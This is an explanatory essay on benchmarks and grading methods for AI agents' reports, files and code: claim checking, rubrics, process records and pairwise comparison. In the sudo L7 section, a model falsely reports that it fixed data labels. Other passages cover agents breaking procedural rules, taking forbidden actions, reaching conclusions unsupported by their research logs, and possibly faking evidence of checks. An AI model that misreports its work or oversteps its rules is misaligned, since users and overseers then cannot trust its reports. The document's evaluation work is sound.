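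Using an application through a browser also reveals almost nothing about its maintainability. This is the only characteristic that ISO/IEC 25010 lists as influencing only maintenance tasks, so a satisfied user may not know that the code is a mess. An evaluator could test maintainability directly by asking a second programmer or agent to add a feature to the finished password manager, such as logins that a family can share, and then checking that the original workflows still succeed. Criteria like those of FrontierCode and *sudo L7* would apply to the result, since the second programmer would be changing existing code.

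## How can a strategic report be graded?

To grade a strategic report, such as one on market entry, someone has to read it and check whether its claims are true and its sources support them, whether the analysis is sound and complete, and whether the report helps the reader decide. Software can also be tested by trying it out in a browser or asking a second programmer to extend it, and these tests have no equivalent for a report.

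A report can do well on one of these and badly on another. Every figure in the insulin-pump report might match its source, yet the report might never consider what happens if the public health insurer refuses to pay. A check of the citations wouldn't expose that gap. Another report might analyze the insurer thoroughly and still leave the board unsure whether to commit money now or wait. Each question therefore needs its own method:

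| What the grader wants to know | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the claims true and supported? | Extract each claim and compare it with its source | The source may be wrong |
| Is the analysis sound and complete? | Apply criteria or notes that an expert wrote for this task | The expert may overlook something or expect one particular answer |
| Does the report help the reader decide? | Ask the reader, or someone who knows the decision well | It is slow, and readers may like bad advice |

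### Checking the claims

*Deep research* systems search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades such reports on 50 tasks in 13 fields, and checks their claims separately from the rest of the grading. A language model reads the report and scores five dimensions: request fulfillment, analytical soundness, structural coherence, format and style, and ethics. A procedure that looks up the evidence scores the other two, information integrity and information sufficiency. It measures, for example, whether the sources support the claims and how reliable and varied those sources are.

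The procedure first splits the report into single claims. A simpler checker would look only at sentences with a citation attached, but writers don't repeat a citation in every sentence that relies on it. So a model identifies the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on. If *C*(*s*) is the set of sources that sentence *s* cites, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, then the sources to check are

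*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*r*), for every *r* in *R*(*s*)

A sentence inherits the citations of the sentences it builds on. In one example, a report cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence attributes this efficiency to layers of different semiconductors and has no citation, so the checker looks for support in the same source. If the model links the wrong sentences, a well-founded claim may look unsupported, but a claim still passes only if the linked source happens to support it.

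The report in the same example claims, without citing a source, that the new panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. The checker classes this claim as unverifiable and doesn't look for evidence. The report may lose points for thin evidence, but nobody finds out whether the claim is true. This is a gap, because a confident claim without a source may be the one that misleads the board.

The evaluation costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, partly because a small model, GPT-5-mini, does the checking. It found about 91% of the claims that experts had annotated. Its verdicts on whether the evidence supported the claims scored about 87 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. That is accurate enough to compare systems across many reports, but a company that relies on one report should still have someone check the figures behind the recommendation.

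Even a correct verdict shows only that a claim matches its source, so a growth forecast copied accurately from a vendor's brochure will pass.

Accuracy rates can also mislead because they leave out the number of citations. *ResearchRubrics*, Scale AI's benchmark of research reports, found that Google's deep research system gave 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, while Perplexity's gave 31, 90% of them accurate. Google's system therefore gave about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity's. Perplexity's system has the better rate but less than a third as many accurate citations. Which system is more useful depends on whether the reader has staff who can find the 21 inaccurate ones.

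A false claim can matter more than many correct ones, so some evaluators fail any work that contains a serious one. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark of 120 legal tasks in which three AI models grade each deliverable. The score for a task is the share of graders that judged the deliverable to meet every criterion, but it drops to zero if the deliverable contains an invented claim that matters to the result.

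### Judging the analysis

Han and colleagues based their grading of the analysis on 80 published standards in 20 fields, such as guidelines for reporting research. They condensed these into 7 dimensions with 25 sub-dimensions, then into 46 criteria and finally 101 items. Some items cover whether a required component is present throughout the report, and others cover how well the writer handles it. The model grader scores each item in the five dimensions it grades on a scale from 1 to 10.

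The same rubric applies to all 50 tasks, but a grader who doesn't know the subject may not notice a logical leap or a misused term. So for each task, an expert in the field also wrote the grader a list of concrete statements about what an adequate report should contain. These statements are much like the regulatory details that the insulin-pump rubric needs.

To see which parts helped, Han and colleagues had five language models grade 45 reports that experts had already rated, two experts per report.

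| What the model grader used | Correlation with the experts | Agreement on which of two reports is better |
|---|---|---|
| Its own overall judgment | 0.63 | 68% |
| The dimensions | 0.66 | 77% |
| The detailed items as well | 0.64 | 76% |
| The expert's guidance as well | 0.73 | 84% |
| Two experts, compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% |

Naming the dimensions helped the models pick the better of two reports, but splitting the dimensions into detailed items didn't help further. The guidance improved the correlation the most. Compared with when they gave an overall judgment, the five models agreed with each other less when they used only the dimensions and items, and more when they also had the guidance. With 45 reports, the smaller differences could easily be chance, but the result suggests that an expert's time is better spent describing what the particular report being graded must get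 right than lengthening a general checklist.

The systems did best on presentation. Here are some of the scores, each out of 10:

| System | Request fulfillment | Analytical soundness | Format and style | Information integrity | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 5.54 | 6.21 | 8.02 | 2.11 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 5.50 | 6.05 | 7.94 | 5.57 | 6.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 5.08 | 5.70 | 7.92 | 2.27 | 5.67 |
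| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 4.57 | 5.14 | 7.18 | 6.92 | 6.41 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4.79 | 5.33 | 7.51 | 6.97 | 6.50 |

Web search greatly improved the evidence but slightly weakened the analysis. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make the problem and the argument less clear. That may explain why Claude lost more than half a point on soundness. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.16, so the effect may depend on how well a model uses what it finds.

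The deep research systems scored particularly low on scope because their reports often didn't state what they covered or the assumptions behind that choice. This can be a serious fault in a strategic report. If the pump report's sales forecast rests on an unstated assumption that the company will sell only to private clinics, the board can't tell that the forecast excludes public hospitals.

However, experts adapted these tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so they resemble requests for a scholarly paper more than a board's request for advice on where to invest. *ResearchRubrics* is closer to everyday use. Its 101 requests include business planning and consumer questions, and each has its own rubric of 20 to 43 criteria. One person wrote the request and the rubric, a second reviewed them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. The benchmark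 took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per request. No language model wrote any of the criteria. *ResearchRubrics* calls the people who did this work experts, meaning that they have a strong science or engineering background and are good at designing tasks, not that they specialize in the subject of the request.

The criteria fall into six categories:

- explicit requirements, which the request states
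- implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect anyway
- synthesis, or connecting information from several sources
- use of references
- communication
- following instructions about things like format and tone

Weights run from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory. A criterion that the report partly meets earns half its weight.

In late 2025, Google's system scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without the half marks, Google's score would have been 61.5%. Implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. That share partly reflects the number of criteria, since implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories. But explicit requirements, the other large category, caused far fewer failures, so the systems seemed worse at inferring what a reader needs than at answering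 what the reader asked. Most of the implicit requirements they missed were optional. Scores also fell as requests needed longer chains of dependent steps.

A report can also reach the right answer through weak analysis. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which uses the same finance and law questions as *PRBench*, found that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, and that they struggled to handle uncertainty. A board needs to follow the reasoning to tell whether the advice still holds when the exchange rate changes.

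All these scores come from 2025 systems and early results with GPT-5.2. Current models would presumably do better, and they might do much better, given that scores on one benchmark of business work have tripled since January 2026.

### Business cases with an instructor's answer

Business schools already have many strategic problems with expert answers. In the case method, students read about a company's situation and recommend what it should do, and the instructor has a written solution. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) turned 238 such cases into BusinessCaseBench, which has 615 questions in 18 disciplines. One question is whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. Another is how much a luxury carmaker is worth given a sharp fall in the currency.

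For each question, an automated procedure turns the instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted items. The model being tested gets the whole case and the question, and a model grader compares the tested model's answer with the checklist and the solution. Patel and colleagues count 339 of the questions as subjective.

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Answers that met every criterion |
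|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The two columns describe the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers nearly nine tenths of what instructors want, but half its answers leave something out. Patel and colleagues regard the stricter score as a lower bound, since many instructors would accept an answer to an open question that misses one point. Whether they would accept it depends on which point is missing, but the weights are equal, so an answer that omits the currency risk loses as much as one that omits a minor competitor.

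OpenAI's models gained about 23 points on the more lenient score in roughly two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and the gains weren't limited to calculations. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all three leading models.

These are strong results on problems that someone has already framed. A case writer has chosen the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and posed a question. In a company, much of the strategic work is doing this. The checklist also favors one solution. A student who argues well for the opposite course might get full marks from an instructor but lose points from a grader who looks for the instructor's reasons.

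### Why one score is 75% and another is 12%

Agents that work in files and applications have to find the facts themselves. Results from two benchmarks of such work seem to conflict on how good these agents are. *APEX-Agents* requires an attempt to meet every criterion, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on it, according to the *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard from Mercor, the company that built the benchmark. The best score reported on *GDPx*, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is only 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

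| | APEX-Agents | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 11, including finance, law, biology and chip design |
| Tasks | 480 in the original version | 206 |
| Length | 1–2 hours for a professional | Up to 8 hours for the agent |
| Scoring | Pass only if every criterion is met, with about four per task | Pass or fail in some fields, a continuous score in others |
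| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 12% |

Opus 5.5 is near the top of one table and leads the other, so the gap doesn't come from testing different models. The choice of fields doesn't explain it either. GDPx gives its 11 fields equal weight and includes several that *APEX-Agents* doesn't cover, but the gap is even wider in law and finance, the two fields that overlap most. Tamindir, a Turkish technology site, reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that every model scored zero in law and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 therefore averages about 15% in the other nine fields. Safety filters lowered its score in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but they presumably had little to do with its zeros in finance and law.

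The tasks are a better explanation. Vidgen and colleagues spread the original *APEX-Agents* tasks over 33 simulated workplaces, and experienced professionals estimated that each task would take them one to two hours. According to Under30CEO, the finance tasks in GDPx put the agent in an invented private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the facts it needs among some 2,000 files. In OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, the prompt supplies everything the agent needs.

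*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how much irrelevant files can lower an agent's score. The researchers ran five agent programs with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and added outdated versions, duplicates and files with conflicting values to the workspace. At the highest level of clutter, four of the programs lost between 9 and 20 points out of 100, and the fifth lost less than 2. The researchers altered at most ten files per task, far fewer than the 2,000 in the private equity deal. A large workspace could therefore explain much of the gap, although the fifth program shows that an agent can be built to handle some of the clutter.

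Scoring rules can also produce a gap this large. The agent in the earlier example, which meets each criterion 95% of the time with independent failures, would pass 81% of tasks with four criteria but only 13% of tasks with 40. This doesn't show that GDPx has long rubrics. According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, GDPx's results page specifies only that grades are binary in some fields and continuous in others. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, which suggests that these fields give little or no partial credit, since eight hours of work would usually earn some.

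Each number also warrants caution. SemiAnalysis had 14 outside companies supply the tasks, and Tamindir notes that these companies sell training data to AI developers. Such companies benefit from showing what models can't yet do. A task that every model fails may be faulty, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found, so it would help to know whether practicing lawyers can pass the legal tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has only about 19.

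*APEX-Agents* has the opposite problem. In January 2026 the best agents scored 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting, close to where GDPx starts. Mercor has since published a revised version of the tasks, so some of the rise to 75.5% may come from the revision. Developers have also had most of a year to learn what such tasks require. But the revision and this experience probably explain only part of the rise, because newer models have improved on many benchmarks over the same period.

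None of these scores measures the percentage of the job that a model can do. They would only do so if the tasks were a fair sample of what people in the job do, weighted by time or value, and if a pass meant that someone could use the result. Mercor selected tasks that produce something gradable, which leaves out client meetings and most of the decisions about what to work on. Kan and colleagues deliberately chose fields where they expect the strongest models to earn the most, rather than a fair sample. They call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around each sector's share of the economy.

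A firm also can't simply hand over three quarters of its assignments to a model that scores 75%, because nobody knows beforehand which attempts will fail, so someone has to check them all. An attempt can fail on one missing point, so a score of 12% doesn't mean that the other 88% of the work is worthless. In an extreme case that The Decoder reports in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the model that met the highest share of criteria on AA-Briefcase fully solved only 3% of tasks.

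### Deliverables made of files

A strategic report usually comes with a spreadsheet, slides and perhaps a few charts, and a grader that reads only the text will miss most of this. Niu and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese internet company Baidu, built DuMateBench from 200 real requests by users of Baidu's agent DuMate. They removed the simplest sessions, so the requests are harder than average.

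Programs first run a checklist of about six items per task. Three quarters of these check whether a file exists or contains required content, and most of the others check its format. Then a model grader judges each file in a way that suits its type. For a spreadsheet it gets the formulas, for a presentation the rendered pages, and for a video a sample of frames. It scores every criterion from 0 to 4 and cites its evidence. The final score for a task is

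*F* = 0.3*P* + 0.7*J*

where *P* is the share of checklist items that pass and *J* is the average score of the files.

When a file doesn't contain enough evidence to judge a criterion, the grader marks that criterion "cannot assess" and counts it as zero. For example, a file with full marks on two of three equally weighted criteria and no evidence on the third scores 0.67. If the grader left out the third criterion, the file would score 1.0, and an agent could raise its score by omitting whatever it had done badly. A zero is therefore sensible when the agent is responsible for the missing evidence, but unfair when the evidence is there and the grader couldn't see it, for example because a chart didn't render. It makes sense to record the two cases separately.

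Missing files also score zero. In one task, the agent had to make 20 slides and an inspection report. It generated the slides, spent its remaining time checking whether text overflowed by a few pixels, and reached the 30-minute limit before exporting anything. A zero seems right, since the user received nothing.

*J* is an average in which every file counts equally, so if the pump company's deliverable consists of a report, a spreadsheet and four charts, the report determines only a sixth of *J*. And because the grader scores each file separately, the report and the spreadsheet could both get high marks even if their figures contradict each other. A rubric for a strategic deliverable should have at least one criterion that covers all the files together, such as the earlier requirement that the financial model reconcile with the text.

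The checklist score was higher than the file score in all 20 combinations of agent program and model. DuMate with Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 0.85, while OpenClaw with the same model scored 0.58. DuMate also did best with each of the other three models, but DuMate's makers built the benchmark from requests by DuMate's own users, which makes this result less impressive.

### How many criteria test strategic judgment?

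These benchmarks don't label criteria as tests of strategic judgment, so any count has to rely on the categories that their makers report. DuMateBench gives the most detailed breakdown of its 2,308 criteria:

| Dimension | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 790 | 34.2% |
| Readability | 275 | 11.9% |
| Functional correctness | 251 | 10.9% |
| Relevance | 245 | 10.6% |
| Factual correctness | 149 | 6.5% |
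| All others, such as visual hierarchy | 598 | 25.9% |

Completeness and readability together make up 46% of the criteria, about seven times the share for factual correctness. None of the named dimensions covers whether a recommendation is wise. Many of the tasks involve code or images and don't call for a recommendation, but about 40% of all tasks are in business, the largest subject area.

DEER weights seven dimensions equally, so analytical soundness makes up one seventh of the score, while structure, format and ethics together make up three sevenths. This weighting raises the systems' overall scores. GPT-5.2 with search has an overall mean of 6.62, but averages only 5.78 on request fulfillment and analytical soundness. Most of the categories in *ResearchRubrics* concern what a report contains or how it reads, and the synthesis category comes closest to assessing judgment. BusinessCaseBench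 asks many questions that require judgment, but its criteria measure how much of the instructor's answer a response reproduces.

These categories probably understate how much judgment the rubrics contain. An expert who requires the pump report to discuss the insurer's decision has judged that this decision matters more than details such as the color of the packaging, even though the criterion looks like a test of completeness. Because the expert has already done this strategic thinking, the grader only checks whether the report discusses the decision.

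A report can score well by listing everything. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score higher, with correlations between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28. The longer reports may have contained more useful information. But a report that mentions 30 risks will satisfy a criterion about any one of them, even if it gives the board no idea which to worry about.

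Rubrics for human graders often require the writer to select what matters most. The case-analysis rubric of IACBE (2024), an accreditation body for business schools, gives its top level to work that describes the problems "central to the case" and makes a well-focused diagnosis. Two graders may disagree about what is central. An expert can reduce the disagreement by writing the answer into the criterion, such as "the report identifies the insurer's decision as the main uncertainty". A list of 30 risks in no particular order would then fail. A report that argues well that some other uncertainty matters more would also fail, unless the criterion allows for such an argument.

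In the insulin-pump rubric, 9 of the 17 points are for criteria that assess the advice itself, which cover the recommendation, the alternative and the uncertainties. Even these criteria can become checks for a heading if the grader accepts, for example, any paragraph called "Alternatives".

None of this establishes whether the report helps the board decide, and none of these benchmarks involves a reader making a decision. A company could test this with little effort by giving the report to two board members separately and asking each what they would do, why, and what news would change their mind. If one would commit the money and the other thinks the report advises waiting, the report is unclear, whatever its score. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because a fluent report can lead both to the same mistake, so the test is most useful after someone has checked the claims and the analysis.

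## What does examining the process add to examining the result?

Suppose the insulin-pump company follows a report's advice to enter a new country, and a year later the public health insurer refuses to pay for the pumps. The advice may still have been sound and the company unlucky, if the report put the chance of a refusal at 10% and that was a fair estimate at the time. An agent can also be lucky, for example by guessing the approval time correctly without looking it up. The record of how the agent worked helps a grader tell good work from luck, and the grader can read it long before anyone knows how the strategy turned out.

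### Outcome bias

People judging the thinking behind a decision find it hard to ignore how the decision turned out, a tendency called *outcome bias*. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

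Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, without having each person rate every version, and found the bias again. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. The participants whom Baron and Hershey asked about it thought they should ignore outcomes but didn't.

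Outcomes are still useful evidence in some situations. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. Results from many similar decisions also show how likely each outcome is. A benchmark with hundreds of attempts can rank agents reasonably well by results alone, because much of the luck averages out. The board has only one report, but with a record of the agent's work it can find out what the agent had learned before making its recommendation, so the outcome adds less.

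### What only the record can show

*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, defines the record of a task as an ordered sequence of events

Ψ = (ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ)

Each event ξᵢ is a request from the user, a tool call by the agent (such as a command), the result of that call, or a reply from the agent. The framework also records what happens on the computer, such as changes to files and network connections. These records are particularly useful because the agent doesn't write them. To grade the pump report, a grader would also want the pages the agent opened, its intermediate spreadsheets and its final message to the user.

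Some lapses are visible only in a record of what the agent did. The agent might claim that it recalculated the financial model after the last change when it didn't. It might cite the regulator's fee schedule without having opened it. If the fee is right, checking it against the schedule won't reveal the problem, but the agent may have taken the number from memory, and the next number it remembers could be out of date. Or the agent might read that the insurer is about to review its coverage of pumps and leave this out of the report. An expert could catch that omission without the record only if they already knew about the review.

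In *sudo L7*, the software benchmark whose grader reads the transcript along with the code, this kind of lapse decided the result of one task. The user wanted the fraud labels in a training dataset to be trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. Sonnet reported that it had fixed one real bug and that its new checks would reveal the other problems, and it explained what it couldn't fix without the actual data.

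It makes sense to fail the attempt for a false claim like the one in Opus's first sentence, as long as the evaluator doesn't read the failure as a sign that Opus is worse at repairing data. A user who believes the claim may train a fraud detector on bad labels, whereas Sonnet's user knows what is left to do. Correcting the sentence would take a minute, but the user would first have to know that it is wrong. Opus's extra repairs took real effort, and a user might reasonably prefer its work once the sentence is corrected.

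An attempt can fail on criteria about truthful reporting in 48 of the 60 tasks, the same number as for criteria about whether the code works. In an internal comparison, Opus tended to investigate more deeply, while Sonnet won tasks mostly by being careful about what it claimed.

### Agent-as-a-Judge and DevAI

The grader in *sudo L7* follows a design that Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues described in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). They wanted a grader that would examine the work step by step, as a human expert would, and built a benchmark, DevAI, to test it. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) credits DevAI as the first use of agentic grading for coding agents, but criticizes it for focusing on whether programs run and produce correctly formatted output.

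DevAI has 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements, and many of those requirements depend on earlier ones. In one task, the agent has to write a script that hides text in images, then save images at the right resolution, then make some that contain the word "FUTURE". Three coding agents, all running GPT-4o, had 30 minutes for each task. Three people independently judged every requirement, which took 58 hours, then spent another 28.5 hours debating until they agreed. Before the debate, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements.

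The agentic grader maps the project's files, reads the relevant ones, retrieves passages from the transcript and then gives a verdict. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving it a memory of its earlier verdicts, but dropped this because one mistake could lead to others. They compared the agentic grader with a plain model grader, which could not look things up, and ran both with and without the transcript. The table shows the percentage of each grader's verdicts that matched the human consensus for each coding agent.

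| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no transcript | 84.2 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Plain model, with transcript | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Agentic, no transcript | 88.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Agentic, with transcript | 92.1 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| One person, on average | 89.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

The agentic grader matched the consensus about as often as a single person did. Some of these agreement rates are weaker evidence of good grading than they seem, because the coding agents failed most requirements. MetaGPT met only 22%, so a grader that rejected everything would have matched the consensus on MetaGPT's work 78% of the time.

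Access to the transcript raised the agentic grader's agreement by less than 4 points for two of the coding agents, and not at all for the third. Most of the agentic grader's advantage over the plain grader came from finding and reading the right files. This is unsurprising because most DevAI requirements concern what the files contain, such as an image's resolution, which can be checked by opening the image. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting graders inspect the work, but weak evidence for grading the process. *AJ-Bench* (2026) later tested graders on 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts, and also found that agentic graders consistently beat plain ones.

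A transcript can even mislead a grader. When given one, the plain grader credited all three coding agents with meeting more requirements, and its agreement with the consensus fell by 15 points for MetaGPT. For OpenHands, about 29% of its individual verdicts were wrong, but the errors cancelled out, so it credited 43.2% of the requirements, almost the same as the human figure of 42.9%.

### Process-graded evaluations from 2026

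More recent benchmarks have criteria for how the agent behaves, and a record of its actions should matter more for these. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects three kinds of evidence on 300 tasks: the agent's transcript, logs from the services it used, and the state of the system afterwards. In 86 of the tasks, rules forbid particular actions, such as closing an unresolved ticket. A program searches the transcript and logs for these actions, and a single match reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, completing the task counts for 80% of the score and recovering from tool failures for 20%.

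In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list has three people with that surname. An agent scores zero if it picks one without asking, as nine of 14 models did in all three attempts. If a grader checked only who received the message, a random guess would pass a third of the time.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace their full procedure. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the whole transcript and the grading program's code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full procedure had found, and 15 of the 118 problems with recovery from tool failures. Human reviewers, who didn't know which grader had flagged each case, agreed with the full procedure on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases.

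This grader missed 12 violations even though it had the transcript, yet Ye and colleagues present this as a failure of graders that can't see the process. With the service logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The result is better evidence that a program should apply any rule it can match mechanically against a list of actions. The model sometimes explained away what the agent had done. A stronger model might do better, and 27 violations is a small sample, but a rule like "do not delete a scheduled job" doesn't need a model's judgment.

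For research reports, *MiroEval* (2026), by the MiroMind Team, grades the process of 13 deep research systems on up to 100 tasks. A model first divides each system's log into steps. It then scores breadth of search, depth of analysis, refinement of earlier conclusions, critical thinking and efficiency. It also checks whether the log's main findings appear in the report and whether the log supports the report's conclusions.

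On the text-only tasks, the systems scored between 60 and 87 out of 100 for carrying findings into the report, but only between 37 and 63 for drawing conclusions that the log supports. Much of what the reports concluded had no clear origin in the recorded research. *MiroEval* offers three possible explanations: the system didn't write down some of its reasoning, didn't log some of its steps, or made something up. Only the last would make a conclusion unfounded, but in all three cases a reader can't trace the conclusion back to the research.

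The process scores correlate at 0.88 with the quality and accuracy of the reports. This figure may overstate how well good research predicts a good report, because part of the process score comes from comparing the log with the report itself. Recalculating the correlation from the published averages for the text-only tasks gives 0.86 with that part and 0.78 without it. The correlation is also based on only 13 systems, and the three from MiroMind, the benchmark's maker, all rank near the top.

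Even a correlation of 0.88 allows large exceptions. Kimi-K2.5 and Manus-1.6-Max both have process scores of 64.2, but Kimi's reports score 75.7 for quality and 65.4 for accuracy, while Manus's score 55.4 and 72.6. The pump company couldn't tell from a process score which of these results to expect. If we leave aside the comparison with the report, Qwen-3.5-Plus had one of the best research processes, but its reports were among the weakest. A good process shouldn't make up for a bad report, because the board will use only the report.

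### Fixed steps, long records and stated reasons

A process criterion can easily penalize an agent for working in an unexpected way. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes evaluators for mostly comparing an agent's record with a single reference path, although many tasks have several valid paths. *MiroEval*'s efficiency score similarly penalizes repeated searches even when the report is excellent. A customer who pays for each search may care about this, but the pump company's board probably won't.

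Even when the steps are required, the number of violations can exaggerate how much is wrong. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that had received perfect scores for their results. In 48 of them, or 83%, the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. But the agent broke one rule, against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, in 128 of 140 attempts. If the 58 attempts are among those 140, the agent broke this rule in at least 46 of them, and doing so often makes no difference to the result. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of more serious violations, such as skipping a required tool and risking a miscalculation.

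A more practical difficulty is that logs are long. In the DevAI experiment, OpenHands processed an average of 1.25 million tokens (word fragments) per task, though much of this was probably the same text read repeatedly. *MiroEval* found raw logs too noisy and verbose to grade directly, so it first divides them into steps, which adds another point where a model can make a mistake. Some commercial systems don't expose their logs at all.

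Grading a long record needn't be expensive, however. In Zhuge and colleagues' study, the agentic grader took about two hours and cost about $31 for a full evaluation, while the three people took 86.5 hours. The plain grader was faster but cost almost as much, because it couldn't select the relevant text. A grader can check whether the agent recalculated a spreadsheet by searching for the calculation instead of reading everything.

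People also learn things from reading records that a score doesn't show. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) say that manual review of records is usually the most important part of evaluation because it shows the different ways a system fails. Evaluators can then turn those failures into criteria. Reading the records may also show that an ambiguous task or a broken test caused a failed attempt.

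The hardest objection is that the reasons an agent writes down may not be what drove its choice. *ClawTrack* (2026) scores how well an agent reasons at each step, but an agent could decide early on to enter the market, then write a balanced discussion of the alternatives. A grader that rewarded the discussion would be grading another piece of writing, not the decision process. *MiroEval* suggests unlogged reasoning as one explanation for its low scores. That would cause the opposite problem, since a grader might penalize an agent for leaving out reasoning that it did but didn't record.

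This objection applies much less to actions. If the record contains no visit to the regulator's website, the agent didn't read the fee schedule there, even if it claims in its reasoning that it did. A recorded visit is weaker evidence that the agent read the schedule, because an agent can open a page and ignore it.

### Asking for evidence instead of a route

A criterion can require evidence that the agent checked something without fixing how it did so. For the pump report, the difference might look like this:

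| Criterion that fixes the route | Criterion that asks for evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the regulator's fee page before it writes the financial section | The agent obtained the fee from a current official source, or the report states that the fee is unconfirmed |
| The agent runs the supplied script to check the spreadsheet | The agent recalculated the totals by some method after its last change to the model |
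| The agent makes at least 20 searches | The agent looked for evidence against its recommendation and reported what it found |

An agent can meet the criteria on the right with an official PDF, a recalculation by hand or one well-chosen search. These criteria also catch some lapses that those on the left miss. For example, an agent would still meet a criterion on the left if it ran the script, then changed a growth rate and delivered a spreadsheet with wrong totals, or if it made 20 searches that all supported its recommendation.

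An agent trained to satisfy these criteria might learn to leave evidence of checks without working carefully, so the grader should also look at what the agent did with the results. If a recalculation exposed an error that the agent neither fixed nor mentioned, the agent shouldn't get any credit for running it.

Sometimes the step itself matters. A user who asks an agent to confirm before it transfers money wants the confirmation even if the transfer would have been correct. Likewise, if the law requires a company to carry out an audit in a set order, the order matters even if the findings are correct. Rules like those in *Claw-Eval* are often enough for these cases, because they forbid specific actions and leave the agent free to choose any other route.

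## Is it better to compare whole deliverables than to score them by criteria?

Someone who knows the business can read two draft reports on the insulin-pump market and pick the better one for the board without a rubric. This is *pairwise comparison*, the main alternative to scoring by criteria. The grader can consider everything, including faults that nobody thought to list, and nobody has to choose weights. But if the board learns only which report won, it doesn't know why, or whether that report is good enough to act on.

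### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained how to turn such choices into measurements in "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927). He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever item seems better at the time. If two reports are nearly equal, the choices will split almost evenly. If one is far better, it will win nearly every time. The split therefore shows how far apart the two averages are. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that report 1 beats report 2 is

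*P* = Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂)/*s*)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average impressions, *s* is the spread of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and a lead of one *s* gives 84%.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952 that is easier to calculate. It gives each item a strength, and an item of strength *a* beats an item of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Elo ratings, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, usually express the same model in points. An item with a lead of *d* points wins with probability

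*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For example, the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, gave the AI agent Manus a rating of 509 in 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 411. The lead is 98 points, so Manus should win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

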